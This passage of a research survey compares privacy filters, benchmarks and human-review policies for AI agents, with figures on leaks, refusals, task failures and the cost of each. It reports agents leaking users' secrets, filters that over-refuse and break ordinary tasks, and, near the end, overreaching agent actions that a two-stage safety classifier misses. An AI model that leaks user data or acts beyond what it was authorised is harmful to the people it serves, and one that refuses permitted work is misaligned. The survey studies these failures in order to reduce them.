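The questions therefore prevented about four failures in every hundred tasks, a benefit of about 20 units. The filter asked the user about roughly a fifth of all values, so if each task had even two values, the burden of the questions would outweigh that benefit. This estimate leaves out smaller losses, such as a hotel being unable to phone a guest about a late arrival. Even so, designers should check whether questions help enough to be worth asking.

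The filter also worked on tasks its designers had not written. With tools from 26 real servers, including Shopify's and GitHub's, silent releases fell from 84% to 3% and every task still succeeded. On 123 web tasks from AgentDAM, a separate privacy test, silent releases fell from 75% to 13%, and task completion fell from 96.7% to 93.5%. At least one value still leaked in a fifth of the web tasks.

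### Planning the whole task

ArguShield rules on one tool call at a time. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, instead have a language model plan the whole task before the agent acts. The planner works in phases:

1. It rates how sensitive the data is and looks for data that would cross from one setting to another, such as a family matter going into a public post.
2. It breaks the task into steps and lists the least data each step needs, where the data came from and what each recipient already knows.
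3. It simulates what each recipient could work out by combining the new data with that knowledge.
4. It checks each flow, including the inferred facts, against the norms of the original setting.
5. It decides whether to go ahead, block the action or consult the user.

If a plan reveals too much, the planner first tries leaving data out, then making it less precise, then masking it. It asks the user only if none of these is enough. A separate agent carries out the approved plan. No code enforces the plan, so the agent can depart from it.

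The accompanying test, PrivacyBench, contains 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, 5,873 tasks in all. The agent works with an invented mailbox, calendar and set of notes, and new messages arrive between tasks. Each secret has a list of people who may know it, but the agent cannot see the list. In one sequence, a plant sitter should receive the door code and the care guide, but none of the user's unrelated secrets. The agent can complete every task without leaking a secret, although the researchers made leaks easier by, for example, placing a secret beside a fact that the task needs.

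| Model | Sequences without a leak, before and after | Average task score, before and after | Tasks in which PrivacyFlow asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 | 73.2% |
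| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 | 63.4% |

Staab and colleagues compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without PrivacyFlow on each task. The filter prevented leaks in 382 tasks and caused new ones in 57. It also fixed 73 task failures but caused 240. Overall, 325 fewer tasks leaked and 167 more failed, so the filter is worth using unless a failed task is at least about twice as bad as a leak. It also made the agent take about four times as long.

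In 201 of the 240 new failures, the agent had not leaked anything without the filter either, so the filter did not improve privacy. Typically, the plan named the wrong recipient or omitted a detail needed for the task. Better planning could prevent many of these failures without causing more leaks.

The remaining leaks also came mostly from the early phases. The researchers examined 200 of them and traced 90% to the sensitivity rating or the plan. Half involved sending more detail than necessary, such as a full street address to someone who only had to confirm a ZIP code. In another case, the planner took a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula.

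A plain privacy instruction, which nearly stopped leaks in Fu and Fu's test, hardly helped here. It raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's leak rate from 10.5% to 13.7% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often as before and got less done. One likely reason is that Fu and Fu's agents could leave a form field blank, while an agent writing an email has to separate a secret from the facts around it.

### How leaks add up

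Without PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks but in only 52.9% of sequences, because a sequence with even one leak counts as a failure. Sequences average about six tasks. If each task has the same independent risk of a leak, the chance of completing six without one is 0.895⁶, or 51%. With PrivacyFlow, the agent avoided leaks in 95.0% of tasks and 75.1% of sequences, close to the 74% that the same calculation gives.

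Without the filter, the agent leaked in 9.6% to 12.4% of tasks at each of the first seven positions in a sequence. The rate did not rise much as the sequence went on, but each additional task gave the agent another chance to leak.

A 5% risk of a leak per task adds up over many tasks. An agent that handles 50 such tasks has about an 8% chance of finishing them all without a leak. To have a 90% chance, it would have to leak in no more than about one task in 475. Ordinary tasks present fewer opportunities to leak than those in PrivacyBench, so an agent in everyday use should complete more tasks before its first leak.

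The cost rule uses the expected number of leaks, which grows in proportion to the number of tasks. At 100 units per leak, the expected cost of leaks over six tasks is 63 units without PrivacyFlow and 30 with it. The share of sequences without a leak is more informative when the first leak does most of the damage. For example, once an employer has learned of a diagnosis, a second email mentioning it does little further harm.

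Some measured leaks are debatable. PrivacyFlow with Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 292 tasks, but in 92 of them the user's request or the earlier context arguably allowed the disclosure. If those 92 count as acceptable, the share of sequences without a leak rises from 75.1% to 82.4%.

Staab and colleagues ran PrivacyFlow on PrivacyLens, an older test with 493 cases. The test recorded 91 leaks, but the agent was at fault in only 47. The rest came from flawed test cases, mistakes by the automated judge or situations with no clear answer. A difference of a few percentage points between two filters may therefore mean little.

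### Filters that ask about nearly everything

PrivacyFlow's coverage, the share of decisions it made without asking, was 96.9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 10.6% with GPT-5.4. Gemini asked in 183 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 5,253, yet they leaked in about the same number of tasks, 292 and 285. Before the filter, GPT-5.4 had 974 leaks and Gemini had 617, so GPT-5.4's questions may have helped.

The test cannot show how much they helped, because a language model played the user and accepted most plans with little resistance. Staab and colleagues also report a score that counts a task as successful whenever this simulated user approved the plan. On that score, GPT-5.4 passed 98.2% of sequences, up from 69.9%.

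The higher figure assumes that any disclosure the user approves is acceptable. It is little evidence of whether a person would have caught the bad disclosures, which a later section examines. If each question carries a penalty of 1 unit, GPT-5.4's questions carry the same total penalty as about 53 leaks, so they would have to prevent more than 53 leaks to be worth asking.

### Why counting only leaks rewards refusal

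An agent that refuses every task leaks nothing, so a test that counts only leaks will rank it first. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. The study gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office-supply items on a shopping list that also contains personal items. An automated search had picked requests on which other agents leaked, so the leak rates are much higher than they would be in normal use.

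Kimi K2.6 leaked on a smaller share of requests than Gemma 4 26B (62.4% versus 67.5%) because it refused more of them (22.2% versus 2.6%). On the requests they attempted, Kimi K2.6 leaked 80.2% of the time and Gemma 4 26B leaked 69.3% of the time.

Counting only completed tasks is also misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 96.6% of its answers and leaked in 98.3%. Yang and colleagues therefore report task completion, helpfulness and refusals alongside leaks. Lahjouji and Colaco would also measure the burden that privacy controls place on the user. They find that few evaluations cover more than two or three of the factors that matter.

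A joint score counts a run as successful only if the agent shares neither too much nor too little. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) used one to test agents that serve a whole team. For example, a scheduling agent may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but it should not reveal that the reason is a medical appointment. Each fact in the test has two labels, one for whether the task needs it and one for which colleagues may see it.

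The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with a strong instruction to protect privacy. When each team member had a separate agent, 80% to 100% of runs leaked a fact, showed one to the wrong colleague or missed one the task needed. A single agent shared by everyone failed every run, but only because the researchers assumed that the whole team could see everything it knew.

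So many runs failed because agents used facts they should have ignored or missed facts they needed. A single agent found 91% to 99% of the facts it needed but also used 19% to 50% of those it should have ignored. Separate agents that passed messages directly to each other usually leaked less but found only 45% to 69% of the needed facts. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, two add-on filters cut leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, but they also cut the share of needed facts the agent had from 97% to between 75% and 78%.

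The agents rarely leaked facts that had nothing to do with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, used 0.2% of purely personal details, but it used 36% of the private details attached to useful facts and 43% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A test filled with obviously irrelevant secrets would make an agent look much safer than it is.

### How the cost ratio changes the ranking

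A joint score avoids rewarding refusal, but it also sets how much each kind of error counts. In PiSAs, a run with one leak and a run with one missing fact both count as failures, so the score weights the two errors equally. A user for whom a leak is 20 times as bad as a missing fact could rank the same systems quite differently.

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) reports how many fields were leaked and how many were wrongly withheld. The study tested several memory systems with an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote 729 emails and chat messages. Across these tasks, the users' stored data contained 1,914 fields that the agent should not reveal and 2,110 that it was allowed to share.

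The researchers also added a permission filter to MilaMem, their own prototype memory system. Before the agent sees a retrieved memory, a language model checks it and passes on sensitive data only if the task clearly needs it. In unclear cases, it withholds the data. With the filter, the agent leaked 16.7% of forbidden fields, down from 35.3%, but the share of permitted fields that reached the message also fell, from 63.1% to 57.5%.

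The joint score is the share of messages that were helpful and leaked nothing. It rose from 30.9% to 46.0% with the filter, the best result of any system. An agent with no memory came second with 33.2%. It wrote a helpful message in only a third of tasks but almost never leaked.

The table shows the percentages converted back into numbers of fields, with the total loss under three weightings. A missing permitted field counts as 1 unit of loss, and a leaked field counts as 1, 2 or 20.

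| Memory | Fields leaked | Permitted fields missing | Loss at 1:1 | Loss at 2:1 | Loss at 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 1,552 | 1,575 | 1,598 | **2,012** |
| Recent history in full | 972 | 73 | **1,045** | 2,017 | 19,513 |
| MilaMem | 676 | 778 | 1,454 | 2,130 | 14,298 |
| MilaMem with the filter | 319 | 897 | 1,216 | **1,535** | 7,277 |

The system with the lowest loss depends on how bad a leak is compared with a missing field. If a leak is no worse, the agent should see the user's whole recent history. The filtered memory is best only when a leak is between about 1.3 and 2.2 times as bad as a missing field. At 20:1, the ratio in the running example, the agent should have no memory. The three other memory systems in the test never have the lowest loss.

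Deciding whether to add the filter to MilaMem is much easier. The filter prevents 357 leaks and withholds 119 more permitted fields, so it is worth adding whenever a leak is more than a third as harmful as a missing field. A filter can therefore clearly improve a system and still leave it too leaky to use.

These figures come from one run, and Goel and colleagues had not checked the language model that judged the messages against human ratings. Permitted fields are also not always necessary, so many of the missing fields may have made no difference to the user. That strengthens the case for giving an agent no memory. But a user whose agent remembers nothing has to supply the same facts repeatedly, and the table does not include that effort.

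With these counts, if one leak is weighted as heavily as 20 wrongly withheld fields, the filtered memory would beat having no memory only if it leaked fewer than 56 of the 1,914 forbidden fields (about 3%) and withheld no more than it does now.

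## Can a filter learn what each user would allow?

A filter can predict most of a user's firm choices after seeing some of their earlier ones. But the predictor that researchers built for AI agents still makes many mistakes. At the setting they tested, anyone who considers a leak more than about 13 times as bad as a withheld item would be better off withholding everything. The predictor does much worse with new users. A filter trained on past choices also repeats the user's mistakes, so it needs a separate way to judge what a task requires.

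### What people told an assistant to share

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people in the US and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. The tasks came from eight domains, including travel, health and finance. For each item a tool requested, participants chose between "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". Each person answered 20 permission questions, and in five of them the researchers included data the task did not need. Every question carried a warning that this might happen.

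Participants over-shared much more often than they under-shared, judged by what the tasks needed. Nine in ten over-shared on at least 15.4% of the items they saw, and only 3% never did. The type of data made a large difference. People over-shared the name of a workplace chat space in 88.9% of cases, but withheld passport data 54% of the time and a child's name 65% of the time, even when the task needed them.

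Many participants over-shared because they misjudged what the task required. The study also asked them which data the assistant would need. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they thought the items were necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that they weren't. Misunderstanding may not explain the whole gap, because careful people may be better at spotting unnecessary items and also less willing to share.

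Participants' answers were regular enough that a filter could plausibly predict them. In entertainment, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. Choices also varied within a domain. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" for 44% of the items that a calendar tool requested but only 18% of those from cloud storage, which held passport scans and visa records. A filter that learned only whether a user shares travel data would miss that difference.

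### How the predictor works

The predictor has two parts. The first is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives the user's past decisions along with their age group, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. It predicts whether the user would allow a new item and states how confident it is.

The second part uses collaborative filtering, the method behind many film and shopping recommendations. It finds people who have made similar choices and predicts that the user will decide as they did. The language model receives these predictions as extra examples, but only the most reliable 35%, because adding the rest made the model less accurate. The language model can also handle types of data that nobody has made a decision about before, which collaborative filtering cannot.

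Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants (5,244 grants and 2,319 denials). They included only "always share" and "never share" answers. More than half of the answers in the study were one of the two "ask me next time" options, so the test left out the items on which people were least willing to commit, which a filter in everyday use would also have to handle.

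The predictor got 85.1% of the decisions right. Sharing everything would have got 69.3% right, because most of the decisions were grants. When limited to its highest-confidence predictions, the predictor was right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of the decisions, leaving the rest to a person or a default rule.

### What its errors cost

At full coverage, the predictor shared 15.2% of the items that users had refused to share (about 352 leaks) and withheld 14.8% of those they had allowed (about 776 items). At the running example's costs of 100 units per leak and 5 per wrongly withheld item, these errors cost about 39,100 units. Withholding everything would cost 26,220 units, because it would leak nothing but wrongly withhold all 5,244 allowed items.

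The predictor correctly shares 4,468 items and leaks 352, or about 12.7 correct shares for each leak. Withholding everything is therefore better than using the predictor if a leak is more than about 12.7 times as bad as a wrongly withheld item. The predictor is better than sharing everything if a leak is more than about 0.4 times as bad as a wrongly withheld item.

The break-even point rises as the filter sees more of a user's decisions. In this table, a task may involve several items.

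| Earlier tasks the filter had seen | Accuracy | Refused items it shared | Allowed items it withheld | Break-even ratio of *L* to *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 4.9 |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 7.0 |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 12.7 |

Accuracy rises most over the first few tasks, by 10.8 percentage points. But even with the longest histories in the study, the filter falls well short of the 20 to 1 ratio in the running example.

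These break-even points would change if the predictor used a different threshold. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for the collaborative filtering part where its two error rates were equal, without factoring in the cost of a leak. Suppose a stricter threshold shared only 5% of refused items but withheld 40% of allowed ones. Its errors would cost about 22,100 units, so it would beat withholding everything at 20 to 1, although its accuracy would fall to about 71%. Wu and colleagues note that a filter acting for people may need to leak less, even if that lowers coverage, and that it could have separate thresholds for each user and domain.

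Using the predictor only for its surest cases might also be enough. It would then decide about 1,959 items and get 110 wrong. If half of those errors were leaks and users allowed the usual 69% of the items, it would rightly share about 24 items for each leak, just enough to justify using it at 20 to 1. If all 110 were leaks, it would rightly share only about 12 for each leak, which is too few. Whether a filter should act on its confident predictions therefore depends on how many of its errors are leaks, as well as on its accuracy.

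The predictor also did much better for some users than for others, which an average doesn't show. It leaked nothing for 37% of them. For the 36 people it predicted worst, only about 69% of the items it shared were ones they had allowed. One of the hardest users to predict was generally willing to share smart-home, travel and health data but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social life. The predictor got 49% of that person's decisions right, no better than tossing a coin. A filter could set aside some of a user's decisions, test its predictions against them, and decide fewer items on its own if it does badly.

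Permissions for some types of data are hard to predict for almost every user. The predictor withheld 87.5% of the payment details that users had agreed to always share, so an agent relying on it could rarely finish a purchase.

### The same idea on phones

Researchers had tried to predict permission decisions on phones years earlier. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 people who used modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. Apps requested sensitive data about once every six seconds, too often to ask about each request, so the phone picked one request a day and asked whether the person would have allowed it. People wanted to refuse 60% of these requests.

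Android had recently begun asking users the first time an app wanted a type of data and permanently applying that answer. In the study, this rule matched people's later answers 84.6% of the time. The researchers' model, which learned from other users and from up to 12 answers by each user, reached 96.8%.

Wijesekera and colleagues separated the two errors, calling them privacy violations and functionality losses. They thought privacy violations were probably worse, because they are permanent. One version of their model reduced privacy violations from 10% of decisions under Android's rule to 4.2%.

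The phone model's task was easier than an agent filter's. It covered ten kinds of permission, and the same apps kept requesting the same data, whereas Wu and colleagues' questions involved 142 types of data. About half of the phone users also either allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so the model needed only about six answers to predict their choices almost perfectly. The other half considered things like whether they were using the app at the time, and the model needed more answers from them. The phone also let every request through, whatever the person answered. People might have refused less often if refusing had stopped their apps from working.

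### Starting with a new user

Without any answers from the user, the phone model was right 66.6% of the time, about the same as Wu and colleagues' predictor with no history. For agents, predicting without history is less accurate than sharing everything, but it leaks far less.

Asking new users to describe themselves helps only a little. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine language models predict the answers of 1,000 people in five privacy studies, including Wu and colleagues' own. The models were given people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, their demographics, but none of their past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of the answers correctly. Most questions offered four or five answers, so comparing this figure with the 66.9% makes the result look worse than it is. But the personal details raised the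 models' average accuracy by only about three percentage points compared with having no information about the person. Stated attitudes were often less useful than experience with AI, because people who say they worry about privacy may still share a lot. A set-up question such as "How much do you care about privacy?" would therefore do little to improve a filter's predictions.

A specialised model does not solve the problem either. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) trained one on 150 of Wu and colleagues' participants and 500 invented participants, then tested it on 51 others using only their background details. Given one item that a participant would always share and one that a participant would not, the model rated the first as more likely about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

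Past decisions are more informative, but a filter needs many of them. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 people whether it was acceptable to pass on private information in everyday situations. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted about 65% of a person's judgements after seeing one earlier situation and 72% after six. Each situation contained nine yes-or-no questions, so six situations required 54 answers, which is more than most users would give before their assistant did anything useful.

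Higher accuracy did not always mean fewer leaks. For most of the 12 models that Guo and colleagues tested, using a person's history reduced one kind of error (sharing too much or sharing too little) more than the other, and sometimes made the other worse. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently reduced both.

### When the filter learns a mistake

All these scores measure agreement with the user, and the user may have been wrong. Suppose someone lets a hotel tool have their passport number because they believe the booking requires it. The filter records this as a preference and sends the number to later hotels, even though the user might have noticed the mistake and refused the next time. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) uses the word "entrenched" for a related problem, in which an agent's wrong guess about a user goes uncorrected and the agent makes it again.

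An accuracy test cannot detect this, because repeating the user's mistake counts as a correct prediction. A filter with a perfect score would over-share as often as its user. Wu and colleagues also do not make clear whether the predictor's test included the unnecessary items they planted. If it did not, the 85.1% figure does not measure how the predictor handles the items that misled people most.

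One reply is that many apparent mistakes are real preferences. A traveller who withholds a passport number from an assistant may want to type it in personally. Wijesekera and colleagues similarly argue that inconsistent answers reflect changed circumstances. Earlier researchers had deleted cases in which someone refused an app's request and later allowed it, but such conflicts arise nearly half the time in real use.

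Guo and colleagues' results partly support this reply. They chose situations in which sharing broke a general privacy norm, yet participants accepted about half of the disclosures. Acceptance fell from 74% for the vaguest, anonymous versions to 29% for detailed ones that named the person. Careless answers would not produce such an orderly pattern. But some participants were judging information about somebody else, and a sender's willingness to share it cannot replace the consent of the person it describes. A filter should therefore apply what it learns from a user's choices only to that user's own data. If a user often shares family news, for example, the filter should not conclude that it may share a relative's diagnosis.

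The reply also fails for the 78% of cases in which people shared unnecessary data that they thought was necessary. These people may have been willing to share whatever the task needed but mistaken about what it needed. Their decisions are good evidence of that willingness but poor evidence of what the task needed. A filter can use the methods described earlier to check whether the task needs an item, and use past decisions only to predict whether the user would allow a necessary item to be shared. It then shares an item only if the task needs it and the filter predicts that the user would allow it. As long as the check on the task works, a mistake learned from past decisions can make the filter withhold too much but cannot make it send something the task doesn't need.

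Learning from similar users also offers some protection, since other people's choices can outweigh one person's mistake. This does not help when most people make the same mistake, as they did with the name of the chat space. It can also introduce new errors. Wu and colleagues' language model tended to follow the recommendations from similar users even when those recommendations were wrong.

Users could also correct what the filter has learned. Wu and colleagues call for controls that let people revoke permissions and give feedback. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a person's past answers into a short profile in plain language. Using these profiles, a model predicted up to 87% of decisions correctly, 6 to 17 percentage points better than a model that knew nothing about the person. A user could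 read a line such as "shares identity documents with travel services" and delete it. But the system revises each profile until it reproduces the person's past answers, including any mistakes, and the user has to find them. Michael and Roesner found few systems in the research literature that let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given.

ARIEL, the system presented in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025), decides a request only when one of the user's earlier decisions implies the answer, and otherwise asks the user. For example, if a user let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, the bank may also have part of the number for the same purpose. A language model ranks types of data by sensitivity and recipients by how much the user trusts them. Fixed rules then use these rankings to compare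 the new request with earlier ones that differ from it in a single respect.

This makes the filter abstain much more often. On 5,000 requests about smart-home assistants, ARIEL running on GPT-5 left 1,190 undecided, while GPT-5 on its own, with the same history and permission to abstain, left only 79. The cases ARIEL left undecided were harder. On a scale of 0 to 100 for recognising what users would share, GPT-5 scored 60 on those cases when it had to answer, and 86 on the rest.

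ARIEL can trace each decision to the user's earlier ones, so a user who objects can find the decision that caused it. But its rules also build on mistaken decisions, so if someone wrongly gave a shop their full social security number, ARIEL assumes they have also agreed to give it the last four digits.

Contradictory answers from the same user are harder still to learn from. One participant refused to share bank details with a finance app for making transactions, but agreed to share them when no purpose was given. Such conflicts accounted for 5 of the 20 ARIEL errors that the researchers examined. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the system has reasoned badly or the person has been inconsistent. Preferences can also change over time, and a record of past answers doesn't show whether a conflicting answer was a mistake or a change of mind. Fawaz and colleagues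 suggest pointing out the inconsistency to the user and asking a specific question about it. This takes more effort than a simple "allow or deny" but could correct every later decision that depends on the answer.

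## Which decisions should go to a person?

A filter should ask a person about the items where an answer would most reduce the expected loss. These are usually items near the sharing threshold, not the ones the filter is least sure about. Each question takes time and attention away from other questions, so a filter should ask less when its reviewers are busy. A second automatic check can save people work, but it lets more leaks through. Such a check suits a coding agent better than a filter that selects items from a whole mailbox.

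### Why the least certain items can be the wrong ones

Suppose a filter must decide whether to share each of five items, and a reviewer has time to check only two. As before, a leak costs 100 units, wrongly withholding an item costs 5 and asking the reviewer costs 1. The last two columns show how much asking reduces the cost, first with a perfect reviewer and then with one who refuses 90% of inappropriate requests and approves all appropriate ones.

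| Risk that sharing is inappropriate | Without asking, the filter | Expected loss without asking | Saving, perfect reviewer | Saving, 90% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Withholds | 2.50 | 1.50 | −3.50 |
| 30% | Withholds | 3.50 | 2.50 | −0.50 |
| 5% | Withholds | 4.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| 3% | Shares | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 1% | Shares | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The filter's estimates are least certain for the first two items. Asking a perfect reviewer about them saves 4 units, while asking about the 30% and 5% items saves 6.25. With the 90% reviewer, asking about the first two items loses 4 units, while asking about the 5% and 3% items saves 4.95. It is uncertain whether the 50% item is appropriate, but fairly clear that the filter should withhold it, because a leak is so much more harmful than withholding.

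A review is useful only if it could change what the filter does. For example, a review has no value if it lowers an item's estimated risk from 60% to 20% but the filter would withhold the item at either level. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from sticking to the original action after hearing the answer.

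The idea was tested on 500 chest X-rays, with an image classifier and five radiologists looking for five conditions. For each radiologist, the majority view of the other four served as the correct answer. In one test, missing a condition carried a penalty of 5 and a false alarm a penalty of 1, and the classifier could consult a radiologist on 20% of the images. Choosing images by the expected value of a review reduced the average penalty per image by 0.191, compared with 0.149 for choosing the images the classifier was least sure about.

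Choosing the images closest to the cost-based threshold saved 0.189, almost as much as the full method, so a designer who knows little about the reviewers can start with this simpler rule. It works less well when costs differ between items. If leaking a phone number means a loss of only 10 units, a 5% risk gives an expected loss of half a unit, which is too small to justify asking a person.

When Shah and colleagues reversed the penalties, so that a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed condition, consulting a radiologist became almost worthless. They estimated that in 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition, no reading would have changed any decision. This was because the classifier's scores rarely came near the new threshold, not because the radiologists knew any less.

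### Lawyers with a price list

Lawyers face a similar problem in US civil lawsuits. Each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's request, except privileged ones, which the law protects from disclosure. Each side lists its privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, in a log so that the other side knows they exist. Irrelevant documents stay with their owner. Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* that accidentally handing over a privileged document can reveal a company's legal strategy, and that the document then loses its protection in all future proceedings too.

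*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) describes a way to choose which documents lawyers should read. Two classifiers estimate the probability that each document is relevant and the probability that it is privileged. The model uses these probabilities to provisionally choose whether to hand the document over, log it or withhold it, based on which option has the lowest expected cost. Junior lawyers then check documents for relevance, starting with those where a check should save the most, and stop when the expected saving no longer covers the cost of reading. Senior lawyers do the same for privilege.

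The researchers asked three experts to think of a real case and put a price on each mistake. All three priced a relevance check at $1 and a privilege check at $5.

| Mistake | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Handing over an irrelevant document | $5 | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Logging a document the other side should get | $150 | $10 | $1 |
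| Logging an irrelevant document | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| Keeping back a document the other side should get | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Keeping back a document that belongs on the log | $15 | $8 | $1 |

Suppose a document is certainly relevant and has a 30% chance of being privileged. Using Expert 1's costs, the average cost is $180 for handing it over, $105 for logging it and $15 for withholding it. The model would therefore provisionally withhold it, even though the other side should either receive it or see it on the log. A senior lawyer can settle whether it is privileged for $5, which is less than the $15 average cost of withholding it, so the model sends the document to a senior lawyer.

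Expert 3 put the highest price on handing over a privileged document, yet with these prices the model had lawyers read nothing. This is because withholding a document never costs more than $1, and reading it costs at least that much. Similarly, if asking a person is worse than wrongly withholding an item, a permission filter should withhold it without asking, however bad a leak would be.

Oard and colleagues had no public collection of legal documents labelled for both relevance and privilege, so they used 199,328 Reuters news stories. In each of 120 tests, one news topic stood for relevance and another for privilege. At Expert 1's prices, the median total cost was $73,000 when the model chose which documents people checked, $94,000 with no human reading and $248,000 when lawyers read everything. The model never sent more than 9.5% of documents for a relevance check or 4% for a privilege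 check in any test at these prices. At Expert 2's prices, using the model was only about 2% cheaper than having no human reading.

Having lawyers read the documents the classifiers were least sure about cost $106,000 at Expert 1's prices, more than having them read nothing. This method ignored the prices both when choosing which documents the lawyers would read and when deciding on the unread ones, for which it used a 50% cut-off. The extra cost came from ignoring prices in both steps, and the test doesn't show how much of it came from choosing the wrong documents to read.

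The model also assumes that lawyers never make mistakes, so it sends them too many documents that may be privileged. At Expert 1's prices, it is worth paying a perfect lawyer to read a document that is certainly relevant until the chance of privilege reaches about 97%. If the lawyer misses one privileged document in ten, the limit falls to about 17%, and above that it is cheaper to withhold the document unread.

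Some checks also cost more than others. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) note in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* that a senior lawyer can cost up to $1,000 an hour and a contract lawyer perhaps $40. They also cite a study in which people took longer to judge sensitive documents than other documents. A filter that assumes every question costs the same will therefore underestimate the cost of asking about sensitive items.

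### Whom to ask, and when to stop asking

The legal model treats all lawyers of the same rank as interchangeable. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method developed for fraud detection that instead picks a particular reviewer for each case. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraud, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each reviewer's workload limit. Assigning them one at a time could use up the best reviewer's time on cases that a colleague would have handled just as well.

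The researchers tested DeCCaF on computer-generated bank account applications and nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the harm from errors by 8.4% on average. In one setting, where missing a fraud was about 17.5 times as bad as refusing an honest customer, errors did as much harm per 100 cases as 3.4 missed frauds with DeCCaF and 4.0 with random assignment. In another of the six settings, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The test fixed how many cases each analyst and the classifier received, so it measures the benefit of choosing the right reviewer but not how many cases people should see.

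Alves and colleagues warn that such a system could give the best analysts all the hardest cases, which would make their records look worse than those of other analysts. They suggest also giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining.

Later work considers other burdens of asking. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) counts the burden of consulting experts while the system is still learning whom to ask. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the effect of a queue. Its system sends a case to an expert only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the combined loss from the review and the delay it causes. Suppose deciding on an item without asking would lose 3 units on average, and the review itself counts as a loss of 1 unit. If nobody is waiting, the filter should ask. If the queue is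 long and one more question would cause delays worth 2.5 units, asking would lose 3.5 units, so the filter should decide by itself.

Their system also has to estimate its own accuracy, and it gets feedback only when it asks an expert. If it overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, it stops asking about that type and never gets the answers that would reveal its mistakes. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume the lowest plausible accuracy until it has enough expert answers, so it asks more at the start. A permission filter has the same problem, because leaks often go unnoticed. Its owner could have it ask about a few randomly chosen items that it would otherwise have shared.

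Asking a reviewer too many questions can also make their answers worse. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. The agent proposed 125 actions. When the system asked about all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it asked only about the riskiest 64% of actions. The result depends on how quickly Turan assumed the reviewer would tire, so the 64% is not a target for real systems. But if real reviewers do tire, the decision to ask a question should take into account its effect on later answers.

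### A strict check and a second look

A filter can also check doubtful items twice before involving a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, released in March 2026 for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but in auto mode a language model decides instead. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and can overturn the verdict.

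| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

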